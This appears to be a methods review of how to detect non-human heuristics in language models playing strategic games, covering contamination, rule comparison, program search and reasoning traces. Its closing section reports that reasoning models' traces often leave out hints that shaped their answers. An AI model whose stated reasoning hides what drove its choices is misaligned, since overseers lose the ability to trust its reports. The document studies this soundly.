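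A rule based on wording or layout could still be part of a model's response to difficulty. Suppose a model picks the first option in 12 per cent of easy games and 60 per cent of hard ones, with the options in random order each time. The model would be falling back on position when its reasoning fails. This would support the claim that difficulty triggers a heuristic, but not that the model has invented a new strategy. It also would not show that the heuristic is non-human, because people also pick options that stand out.

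### Human reactions to the same versions

People react to stories too. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recount, Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed in 2004 that people's cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. A model's reaction to a story is therefore evidence of non-human play only if it differs from the human reaction in size or direction. If the friends story raised cooperation by 20 points in people and by 99 points in a model, only the extra 79 points would be unusual.

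Measuring this requires human data on the same versions, which many studies lack. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran human experiments in only two of their games, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes (in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes).

The 11-20 game is a partial exception, because Arad and Rubinstein also tested people on variants of it. In one, asking for 20 still pays 20, but asking for any lower number pays 17 before the bonus. This changes the equilibrium, so the variant isn't payoff-equivalent, but people's choices hardly changed. GPT-3.5, which had spread its answers widely in the original game, now asked for 19 in every session. Without the human data, GPT-3.5's shift could have looked like an ordinary response to the new payoffs.

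The human players should also come from the same population for every version of the game. Gao and colleagues gave the original game to 143 people in the United States, who generally reasoned less deeply than the Tel Aviv students. If the Tel Aviv students' answers to the original game were compared with Americans' answers to a reworded one, the difference between the two groups could look like an effect of the wording.

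## Separating a rule from memorised solutions

A model may make the same choice under every wording of a game without following a rule. It may instead be repeating an answer to that game from its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. For example, Arad and Rubinstein published the 11-20 game in 2012 with its equilibrium and their students' choices, so a model's training data may include the equilibrium range of 15 to 20, or the finding that most people ask for 17 or 18.

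A model that always gives a memorised textbook answer looks as if it is following a fixed rule. It may also give the memorised answer to a similar game instead of the one it is playing. For example, a model that mistakes the uneven version of matching pennies for the ordinary one will play each move half the time in either role, and will seem to have a rule of its own.

### Named games and anonymous games

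Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on matrices of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. The games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to give a mixed strategy for each player, and had four attempts at each of 50 games per size. A game counted as solved if the best attempt had low exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by switching to best responses. If A contains the row player's payoffs, and p and q are the row and column players' strategies, exploitability is

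$$E = \frac{\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j}{2(\max A - \min A)}$$

The cut-off was 0.10, which is generous. Suppose the row player earns 3 or −1 in the first row and −2 or 4 in the second. In equilibrium, the row player picks the first row 60 per cent of the time, and the column player picks each column half the time. A model that recalls the answer to matching pennies and gives both players an even split has an exploitability of 0.5/12, or about 0.04, so it passes the cut-off.

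The table shows the percentage of games solved.

| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | not tested |
| Equal probabilities for all actions | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin in fixed actions | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on solutions | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on scores only | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

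Nie and colleagues say the untrained model's accuracy on textbook games is perfect, and conclude that it looks up answers by name. But they don't list the textbook games or show the scores. The textbook games may also have been easier. The prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in fixed actions, while many random games require players to mix their actions. If no two payoffs are equal, about 67 per cent of random 2×2 zero-sum games have an equilibrium in fixed actions, compared with 30 per cent of 3×3 games and 4 per cent of 5×5 games. A better test would present the same matrix with and without its name.

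Formatting may also have caused the low scores. The model had to answer in a strict data format, and the larger Qwen3-32B followed it only 8 per cent of the time. Still, the untrained 9B model solved less than half as many 2×2 games as maximin would have, so it wasn't using that rule reliably.

The solved examples lowered success on 2×2 games from 17 of 50 to 5 of 50. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model matched new games to the examples instead of working out the answer. This would be recall of a similar game from the prompt rather than from the training data.

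They then trained the model on freshly generated 2×2 and 3×3 games. One version learned from correct solutions, and another received only a score based on exploitability. Both improved on larger games they had never seen, although the second version's results varied widely between training runs (it solved 58, 40 and 14 per cent of 5×5 games). The improvement was smaller when only the first attempt counted. The version trained on solutions solved 33 per cent of 5×5 games on the first attempt, instead of 61, and the untrained model solved none.

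Since the test matrices were new, the trained models couldn't have memorised their solutions. Reordering the rows and columns barely changed the models' scores, so the models weren't relying on position either. Another test hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 matrix by adding actions that a rational player would rule out. The version trained on solutions solved 95 per cent of these games but only 1 per cent of ordinary 12×12 games. It had learned something that carries over to new games, but only up to a certain difficulty.

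### An altered prisoner's dilemma

Changing the payoffs of a famous game tests recall more directly, because the recalled answer may no longer be the best one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) did this with the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. It tested eight model configurations from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1.

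In the table below, the last column is a stricter version that they did not run.

| Outcome for the player | Original | Altered | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Player cooperates alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player defects alone | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best response to cooperation | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Best response to defection | defect | defect | cooperate |

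If the other player in the altered game cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q on average, and defecting earns 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Cooperating is therefore better if q is above one third.

Each game lasted 16 rounds. Two players who always cooperate earn 64 points each in the original game and 96 in the altered one, while two who always defect earn 32 each in both. The table shows average points for models playing copies of themselves with the basic prompt.

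| Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 46.6 |

The figures in the last column must come from a version with altered payoffs, perhaps with new names as well, because two copies can't both average 96 points under the original payoffs. The paper presents these figures as the result of renaming the actions.

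The paper doesn't report how often models kept the old answer, but this can be roughly estimated from the points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama always cooperated with their copies in both games, so we can't tell from these runs whether they detected the change. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking is more informative because it switched from constant defection to constant cooperation. However, it averaged only 70 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. R1 mostly kept defecting. Its average and spread over five runs match one run of full cooperation and four of almost constant defection.

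R1 may have been repeating the textbook answer, or it may have been making the maximin choice, since defecting in the altered game guarantees 2 points instead of 1. The stricter version separates these explanations because cooperating is better against any opponent and also guarantees more points.

In the altered rock-paper-scissors, a win of paper over rock counts triple. The equilibrium is to play scissors 60 per cent of the time, and rock and paper 20 per cent each. Georgousis and colleagues report that many models stayed close to one third each. An opponent who always plays paper would gain an average of two thirds of a point per round against such a model. The even split looks like a recalled answer. It isn't evidence of a non-human rule, because people also chose the three moves about equally often in the uneven version in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Total points don't help when a model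 plays a copy of itself, because the two copies average zero in a zero-sum game however they play.

### When a model follows neither the payoffs nor the textbook

A model that ignores changed payoffs isn't necessarily recalling anything. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows this with twelve fairly small open-weight models and the ultimatum game, in which two players split 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player rejects the first player's offer, and people often reject offers below about 30. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting.

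Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish a model that recalls a human threshold from one that bases its threshold on the payoffs. In the original runs, where each model played both roles, seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same set of offers from 10 to 50.

Only a small version of R1, the one model trained for reasoning, had the right threshold. It rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it had recalled the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when rejecting was worth 40, which neither recall nor the payoffs would explain. An overall rejection rate would have hidden these differences.

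Bin Tareaf also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting at the end is familiar from the ordinary game but had no benefit here, so recall is a plausible explanation.

### Teo's retrieval account

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general reason why models and people differ. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. It writes a person's choice as a standard solution plus a deviation, and a model's choice in a famous game as the standard solution alone:

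$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{LLM}} = y_{\text{strategic}}$$

People can't carry out all the calculations a game requires, so they take shortcuts, which produce δ. A model can avoid these calculations by retrieving a solution that someone else has worked out. In a new game it has to compute, and its own limits then produce a different kind of δ. Teo extends this to reasoning models, whose depth should depend on computing budget and context length rather than on memory or attention.

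The paper proposes four tests of whether deviations have a structure, and whether it is a human one.

- **Conditional dependence** means that δ varies with features such as the stakes, the framing or whether the opponent is a specific individual. Random error wouldn't vary in this way. Teo expects people to deviate more against a named opponent, and models in new games to deviate according to how closely the game resembles their training data.
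- **Distributional asymmetry** means that deviations lean to one side, with a skewness above 0.5 in the predicted direction. This would support a specific motive such as loss aversion, which should push choices in opposite directions for gains and losses.
- **Path-dependence** means that a choice in a repeated game depends on the player's previous choice, even after controlling for the state of the game. Teo expects this in people but not in models.
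- **Paraphrase-robustness** means that δ stays about the same over at least five rewordings, with a standard deviation below 20 per cent of the mean. Teo expects people to pass and a model that imitates retrieved examples to fail.

These tests would help describe deviations, but they don't identify retrieval by themselves. Foster's experiment found strong path-dependence in Gemma 4, which balanced its choices exactly when it could see its earlier ones. A memorised answer may also survive rewording if the model still recognises the game. δ also depends on which solution the analyst subtracts, and Teo allows either an equilibrium or a level-k choice. In the 11-20 game, the average request is 16.75 in equilibrium and about 17.1 among the Tel Aviv students, so the average δ is close to zero even though the two distributions are very different.

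The claim that models play the standard solution in famous games also looks too strong. Teo's own review includes a study by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people, so the model was further from the equilibrium than people were. The model could still have retrieved descriptions of cooperative behaviour, but allowing for this makes the retrieval account harder to refute. Teo recommends searching public training data for a game's payoffs and names before testing any model on it, to guard against such after-the-fact explanations.

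### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated games | A memorised solution to that game | Habits from similar games |
| Altered payoffs | Repetition of the original answer, if it is now clearly worse | A misread rule, or no response to payoffs at all |
| Disguised story and labels | Recall triggered by a name or story | Recognition from the payoffs |
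| Asking the model to name the game | Little by itself | Recall without naming, or naming without recall |

Researchers often disguise familiar games because it is easy to do. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) call the actions blue and yellow and never mention prisons. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaces the usual names in rock-paper-scissors. But both experiments keep the payoffs, so a model might still recognise the game from its structure.

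Asking a model whether it recognises a game is a weak test for memorised solutions. Bin Tareaf asked models to name each game from its instructions, and their answers did not predict how they played. The question should come in a separate session, as in that study, because asking it during the game may prompt recall.

Generated games, whether matrices or the card games of *GENSTRAT*, protect best against memorised solutions. A new version of a known game, such as Ring 11-20, also makes the published answer useless. In either case, a model may still apply a habit it learned elsewhere, such as choosing the lowest of several equally good numbers. This transfer is evidence that the model follows a rule, but it weakens the claim that the model invented the rule for that game.

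Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model is recalling a solution. In one of Bin Tareaf's experiments, 24 copies of a model had to agree on a name from a list of ten. In five models with detailed records, the copies agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name listed, and Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were retrieving a memorised result. When each copy saw the list in a different order, the copies still agreed, but only after 75 to 129 interactions, which revealed a process of coordination that the shared order had hidden.

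### The lowest number in the equilibrium range

The rule "choose the lowest number in the equilibrium range" is especially open to contamination. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's evidence for it comes from the 11-20 game in nearly its published form, and a model must recall or compute the range before it can choose the lowest number. A model that answers 15 could have recalled the range and then applied a real tie-breaking rule.

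Changing the bonus separates recall from computation. A bonus of 12 shekels narrows the equilibrium range to 16 to 20, and a bonus of 30 widens it to 13 to 20. Bin Tareaf's altered version rewards exceeding the other player. If the bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly one shekel more, the lowest number that either player ever asks for can never earn it. Any such number below 20 would pay less than the 20 shekels a player is sure to get by asking for 20, so the only equilibrium is for both players to ask for 20.

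| Version | Computes the range, picks its lowest number | Recalls 15 to 20, picks its lowest number | Picks the lowest allowed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 12 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Original bonus of 20 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Bonus of 30 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Bonus for one more | 20 | 15 | 11 |

A prompt can test the tie-break alone by giving the correct range and stating that every number in it has the same average payoff. A model that answers 16, 15 and 13 in the first three versions uses the tie-break, even if it can't find the range by itself. A model that answers 15 each time either isn't using this information or defaults to 15.

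Recall is a less likely explanation for requests near 11. Bin Tareaf measured how far each model's requests in the original game were from the students'. On this measure, always asking for 11 scores 0.678 and always asking for 12 scores 0.576. Qwen3-8B scored 0.576 with almost no variation, so it seems to have asked for 12 almost every time. Qwen3-4B scored 0.637, which is only possible if most of its requests were at or near the bottom of the range. No standard solution recommends 11 or 12, and none of the students asked for 12. But a constant 12 doesn't fit the Endpoint rule either, and unfinished undercutting or a misreading of the game's rules could explain it.

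A model could also look human because it recalls what people chose. Of the twelve models, Qwen3-32B came closest to the students, with a score of 0.062. It may have reasoned as they did or reproduced their published choices. If it kept asking for 17 or 18 even when the bonus rewarded asking for more, recall would be the much more likely explanation.

### Whether a rule recombined from human text can be non-human

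A model might pass these tests and reliably pick the lowest number in a range it has computed. It may still have combined two ideas from human text, because people have written about equilibria and about choosing the smallest or most cautious option. Teo holds that even behaviour that looks like a shortcut can be a recombination of human examples. One could therefore argue that the rule is human in origin and that the model has only applied it in an unusual setting.

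The opposing argument is that a rule is non-human if people don't use it, even if its parts come from human sources. On this view, if no one plays the 11-20 game by computing the range and taking its lowest number, that rule is non-human even if each step is familiar. Almost everything a language model does draws on human text, so excluding recombined rules would exclude almost every candidate by definition. Training can also produce rules without human examples of the solution. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, one version of the model received only scores for its strategies, although it had already learned from human text.

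The second answer is more useful for deciding whether a model can stand in for human subjects, but showing that a model invented its rule requires more evidence. Researchers would have to search the training data for the rule and close variants of it, which outsiders can do only when those data are public. Even if the search found nothing, it would not show how the model acquired the rule.

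## Inferring and discovering rules from choices

After ruling out noise, wording and recall, a researcher still has to work out which rule produced a model's choices. They can list candidate rules and calculate which one makes the choices most likely, or have a computer search for a rule that nobody has listed.

### Comparing the rules on a list

Suppose a model plays ten versions of the 11-20 game. The ranges and bonuses vary, but every version has ten options, and the lowest allowed number always differs from the level-1 choice. The model picks the lowest number seven times, the level-1 choice twice and another number once.

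A rule that never errs would give these ten choices a probability of zero, so each candidate needs an error rate. If the player trembles with probability ε and k of the ten choices fit the rule, the likelihood of the whole series is

$$L = \left(1 - \tfrac{9}{10}\varepsilon\right)^{k} \left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)^{10-k}$$

For the lowest-number rule, k is 7. The likelihood peaks at about 3 in a million, when ε is one third and the rule therefore predicts 70 per cent of choices. For level 1, k is 2 and the peak is about 1.6 in 10 billion. The data are almost 20,000 times as likely under the lowest-number rule as under level 1. Random choice gives a likelihood of 1 in 10 billion, so level 1 fits barely better than no rule.

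This calculation can only rank the rules on the list, so it would miss a rule such as "pick the first number mentioned" if that rule wasn't on the list.

### Lists that grow with every anomaly

The lowest-number rule leaves three choices unexplained. A researcher might propose that the model sometimes switches to level 1, which accounts for two of them, and then add a third rule for the last. Adding a rule never worsens the best achievable fit, so a researcher who adds one for every anomaly will eventually be able to fit any data.

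Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl". They studied theories in which people choose among a toolbox of simple strategies, which critics had faulted because theorists can always add another tool. They address the problem by averaging the likelihood over all possible error rates and mixing proportions, instead of using the values that fit best. A larger toolbox can produce more patterns of choice, so on average it gives each pattern a lower probability. The ratio of two models' averages is a Bayes factor.

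The table applies both methods to the ten choices, giving equal weight to all parameter values in the last column. Random choice scores 1.

| Candidate | Likelihood at the best values | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest number | 31,000 | 12,000 |
| Lowest number or level 1 | 410,000 | 42,000 |
| Those two and a third rule | 3,300,000 | 58,000 |

The third rule multiplies the likelihood by 8 at the best values, but it multiplies the average likelihood by only 1.4. Even 1.4 overstates the rule's support, because the researcher added the rule after seeing the choice it explains.

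A Bayes factor compares two models but doesn't show whether either predicts well. So Scheibehenne and colleagues also generate new choices from each fitted model and count how many match the real ones.

### Recovery tests

A method that always reports the best-fitting rule will report one even for a player who has none. Recovery tests measure how often this happens. The researcher simulates players who follow known rules with realistic errors, players who follow no rule, and players who follow a rule that isn't among the method's candidates. They all play the same games as the language model, and the researcher counts how often the method gives the correct answer.

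In the ten-game example, a player who chooses at random matches one of the two rules more often than the other in 71 per cent of simulations, and so gets a false label. If the researcher requires at least four matching choices, false labels drop to about 3 per cent. This stricter method still identifies about 90 per cent of players who follow one of the rules but choose at random half of the time.

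Scheibehenne and colleagues simulated players who made 80 choices between two options, using strategy A, strategy B or a mixture. When a player always used A without error, the Bayes factor was 40 in favour of A alone over the toolbox. When the player used A for 64 choices and B for 16, the Bayes factor was 19 in favour of the toolbox.

Errors made it much harder to identify the correct model. If a player always used A but chose at random half of the time, the factor of 40 fell to 4. If a player used both strategies equally with the same error rate, the evidence favored the toolbox by a factor of 8 with 80 choices and 84 with 160. With purely random players, the method couldn't distinguish between the models, since each of them includes random choice as a special case. A researcher who looked only at which model had the most support could miss that the player had no strategy.

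### Prisoner's dilemma games that match no listed rule

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested five newer commercial models, each playing a copy of itself in 2,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts stated the payoffs as penalties, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. They then compared each player's moves with a fixed list of four textbook rules.

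| Rule | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit for tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

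The study reports that most games matched no textbook rule cleanly. The next table shows how often exactly one rule fitted all ten moves, and the average number of moves that broke the nearest rule. "Small" covers the two lowest scales, where no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | One rule fits, small stakes (per cent) | One rule fits, larger stakes (per cent) | Moves off the nearest rule, smallest stakes | Moves off the nearest rule, largest stakes |
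|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 3.5 | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9.8 | 7.6 | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32.2 | 15.6 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1 | 53.6 | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.6 | 17.1 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen moved further from the rules as the stakes rose, while GPT showed no clear trend. Fewer of Grok's games fitted exactly one rule even though its moves got closer to the rules, probably because Grok mostly cooperated at high stakes. When both players cooperate throughout a game, they fit three of the four rules at once, so the game doesn't count as fitting exactly one.

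### Why unmatched play is not yet a new rule

Occasional slips alone can produce many unmatched games. A player who follows tit for tat but slips in 10 per cent of rounds will break the rule at least once in 65 per cent of ten-round games. A player who slips in 20 per cent of rounds will break it at least once in 89 per cent of games and twice per game on average, which is close to the averages for Claude and GPT. A player who flipped a coin every round would be a little over three moves from the nearest rule. The software can also create mismatches, because it recorded a defection whenever it failed three times to read a model's answer.

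The list of four rules was also short. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 known strategies as opponents and reference points, including nine that are not on the list. One is suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player. Against a partner who always cooperates, it defects once and then cooperates for nine rounds, and none of the four rules fits that sequence.

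A much longer list has the opposite problem. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had models play against 240 classical strategies. Ten rounds with two options each allow only 1,024 sequences of moves. Given the opponent's moves, a rule without randomness fits one sequence exactly, and ten more if one slip is allowed. Four such rules cover at most about 4 per cent of the sequences, but 240 could cover all of them. Many classical strategies overlap, so the real coverage would be lower, but a match would still mean very little.

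The payoff-scaling study used a small neural network, trained on simulated players, to label games that the four rules alone could not classify. The network identified the correct rule for 98.5 per cent of simulated players like those it was trained on, and for 93.6 per cent when the noise level was different. It recovers the four rules well, but it can only assign one of them, so these results don't show how it would label a player who follows a fifth rule. About 95 per cent of its tit-for-tat labels and 97 per cent of its win-stay lose-shift labels went to games that no rule fitted exactly, so the researchers treat a label as a sign that the play resembles that rule.

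In all five models, a player's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. This looks like a habit of repeating oneself, which researchers have also documented in people. Part of the pattern may come from the prompts, which described some players as cooperative and others as selfish. Qwen, for example, cooperated far more when the prompt called it selfish. When data from games with mostly cooperation and games with mostly defection are pooled, a player's move will tend to match its previous one, even if no player pays attention to its own last move.

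To claim a new rule, a researcher would have to state what the rule prescribes after each history and show that it predicts new games better than the known rules do. Longer games would also help, since ten rounds leave some of the histories in the table untested.

### Searching for rules that nobody has listed

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wang and colleagues had a computer write the candidate rules. They started from an existing data set in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. Seven of the bots follow a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last one. The other eight count patterns in the player's moves, predict the next move, and play the move that beats it.

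In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against each of the same bots. For every move, the model received the rules and the full history of the game. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-pattern bots. GPT OSS got worse as the games went on. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex fixed-pattern bot.

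The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. Each program receives both players' latest moves and the points, updates a memory and returns a probability for each possible next move. It can have up to ten adjustable numbers, which the researchers fit to the data. The search started from a program that gives every move a probability of one third.

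AlphaEvolve scored the programs on two measures. The first was fit, roughly the typical probability that a program gave to the move the player actually made, measured on games that the researchers had not used to set its adjustable numbers. The second was Halstead effort, a standard measure of how hard code is to understand:

$$E = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2} \cdot (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$$

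Here N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators (such as plus signs) and operands (such as variables) in the program, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. A program with lower effort is simpler.

Some complicated programs fitted only slightly better than much simpler ones. Wang and colleagues therefore chose, for each type of player, the simplest program that came close to the best fit:

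$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi \in PF} \left\{ s(\phi) \;\middle|\; \ell(\phi) > \max_{\phi'} \ell(\phi') - 0.005 \right\}$$

Here, s is simplicity, ℓ is fit on games the search had not used, and PF is the set of programs that no other program beats on both fit and simplicity.

### How well the programs predicted

The researchers compared AlphaEvolve's best programs with three other models of behaviour: equilibrium play, a learning model from behavioural game theory, and a neural network that can learn almost any pattern but is hard to interpret. They extended the behavioural game theory model to learn separately for each of the 81 possible combinations of moves in the last two rounds.

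AlphaEvolve's programs predicted the choices of people and all four language models better than equilibrium and the learning model did. They did about as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS, and better for the other three language models. Because the network is so flexible, this is good evidence that the programs captured most of the regularity such a network could find in the data.

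In the most direct test of differences between people and models, Wang and colleagues tried each player's selected program on every other player's games. They refit the program's parameters each time, so the test was whether its structure suited the other player. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 worked well on one another's data, coming within 0.017 of the best fit. The human program predicted each model less well than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people less well than the human program did.

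### What the programs contained

All five selected programs combine two familiar ideas, learning which moves have worked well and recording what the opponent has done. They differ mainly in their record of the opponent.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Size of the record | Also learns from moves it did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it makes each move | 3 numbers | no |
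| GPT OSS 120B | How often it makes each move | 3 numbers | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows its previous one | 9 numbers | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows its previous two | 27 numbers | yes |

A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A record of which move follows which shows that paper comes after rock, so a player who has just seen rock should play scissors.

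People also beat this bot more often than chance, so they can't have relied on frequencies alone. The other part of the human program accounts for this by learning what has worked after particular moves by both players. The program also gives the opponent's recent moves more weight, and at the highest setting it uses only the latest one. The contrast between people counting moves and models looking for sequences is therefore less sharp, because the human program can also respond to the last round. It learns the right response by trial and error, while the stronger models' programs also predict the opponent's next move from its earlier ones.

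### A new heuristic or a larger version of a human one

This difference doesn't meet the definition of a novel heuristic. People and models both learn from results and track the opponent, and going from 3 numbers to 9 or 27 makes the same kind of record larger. Learning from moves one didn't play is also established in models of human learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program has an additional tendency to play the move that beats its own last one, but this is the familiar upgrade.

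If people can't keep 27 running counts during a game, they can't use a strategy that depends on them, whatever its other components. A memory difference that large is arguably a difference in kind. But it doesn't support the claim that models fall back on strange shortcuts, because the stronger models' programs use more of the available information than the human program does.

The study also did not look for shortcuts that players take when the game becomes more demanding. Each program describes a player's average behaviour against all 15 bots, so a rule that appears only against the hardest ones could disappear in the average. Fitting separate programs to play against the easiest and hardest bots would be a more direct test.

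### How much weight the programs can bear

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. They compared the programs selected for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the alternatives by having a language model summarise the ideas in each program. Among the programs that no other beat on both measures, nearly all learned values from results, and most of those with a good fit also kept track of the opponent. The check didn't cover the size of the record, on which the main finding is based. Enlarging the human program's record to 9 numbers and shrinking Gemini's to 3 would show how much the size affects prediction.

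The cut-off of 0.005 also affects which program represents a player. At a typical probability of 0.49 per move, a drop of 0.005 is small for a single move but makes the moves in one 300-round game about 20 times less likely. A researcher comparing programs by likelihood alone would therefore choose the more complicated program, which may contain different ideas. There is a good case for preferring simple programs, but the selected program's contents then depend partly on how much simplicity the researcher demands.

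Pooling people may make the human program look simpler than any individual's strategy. Most people played a single game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all of them. Suppose half the players repeat a winning move and the other half switch. Each person follows a clear rule, but on average the group seems to ignore wins. The data for each language model, by contrast, come from that model alone. The researchers acknowledge that they describe average behaviour in one game, and that expert players would probably track their opponents in more detail.

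The search may have favoured familiar ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, and it was prompted to write "candidate models of human behavior" even when the data came from a language model. The search could change any part of a program, but Gemini suggested the changes and had been trained on the existing theories. The search's failure to find a non-human rule is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

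All the authors disclose that they worked for Google during the study. Google makes AlphaEvolve and two of the four models tested. The results don't obviously favour Google's products, since GPT-5.1's program has the largest record of the opponent. Still, an independent replication with another search tool would be valuable.

The study also doesn't test whether AlphaEvolve can recover a known strategy. Wang and colleagues checked that the programs reproduce the players' win rates when given the same game histories, but several different programs might pass that check. They could simulate one player who counts single moves and another who counts pairs, have both play the 15 bots, and run AlphaEvolve on the results. If it returned a program that keeps 9 counts for the player who kept only 3, the reported difference between people and models would be much less convincing.

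### Using a search to test the Endpoint rule

A similar search could test the Endpoint rule without being given the rule. Each program would receive the allowed range, the bonus and the order of the options, and return a probability for every number. The search would need choices from many versions of the 11-20 game. The prompt should ask for models of a player's behaviour without specifying that the player is human.

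The researcher would first run the search on simulated players. For players who follow the Endpoint rule but err in a fifth of games, the search should return a program that picks an endpoint. For players who choose at random, it should find no program that predicts choices in new games better than giving every option equal probability. If the search then produced the Endpoint rule from a real model's choices, but not from the choices of people who played the same games, the rule would no longer depend on a researcher noticing and naming a cluster.

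## Naming the rule: reasoning traces, judges and internal evidence

A rule that predicts a model's choices still needs a name, and often several names fit. Suppose a model plays the 11-20 game 100 times, with the numbers listed from 11 to 20, and answers 11 in 90 runs. "Prefers endpoints", "avoids the middle" and "picks the first option listed" all fit those 90 answers. The table shows what each name predicts in three other versions of the game, counting the central 40 per cent of the numbers as the middle.

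| Version | Prefers endpoints | Avoids the middle | Picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20, in ascending order | 1 or 20 | 1 to 6 or 15 to 20 | 1 |
| 11 to 20, in descending order | 11 or 20 | 11 to 13 or 18 to 20 | 20 |
| 11 to 20, in mixed order starting with 15 | 11 or 20 | 11 to 13 or 18 to 20 | 15 |

An answer of 1 in the ascending version fits all three names. In the mixed order, an answer of 15 fits only the first-option name, and an answer of 12 fits only "avoids the middle". "Avoids the middle" is hard to refute because it allows so many answers. With ten numbers, a random player would fit it in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for "prefers endpoints".

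### Reasoning traces as evidence

The obvious place to look for a rule's name is the model's reasoning trace, which is a good source of hypotheses. For example, o3-mini remarked that 15 is the lowest number in the equilibrium range, a tie-break few people would have thought of otherwise. Traces can also closely match choices, as they did in Ring 11-20 when the prompt gave the opponent's level. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models were much more reliable than models without reasoning training at describing cues that had influenced their answers. They point out that their tasks were artificial and tested only this aspect of faithfulness (how well the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer).

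A less encouraging result comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), as recounted in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user, and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent, and traces that left the hint out tended to be longer. Both models were among the eight in the 2025 study of heuristics. If Claude's rate carried over to games, which nobody has shown, 75 out of 100 choices caused by the order of the options would come with a trace that didn't mention the order.

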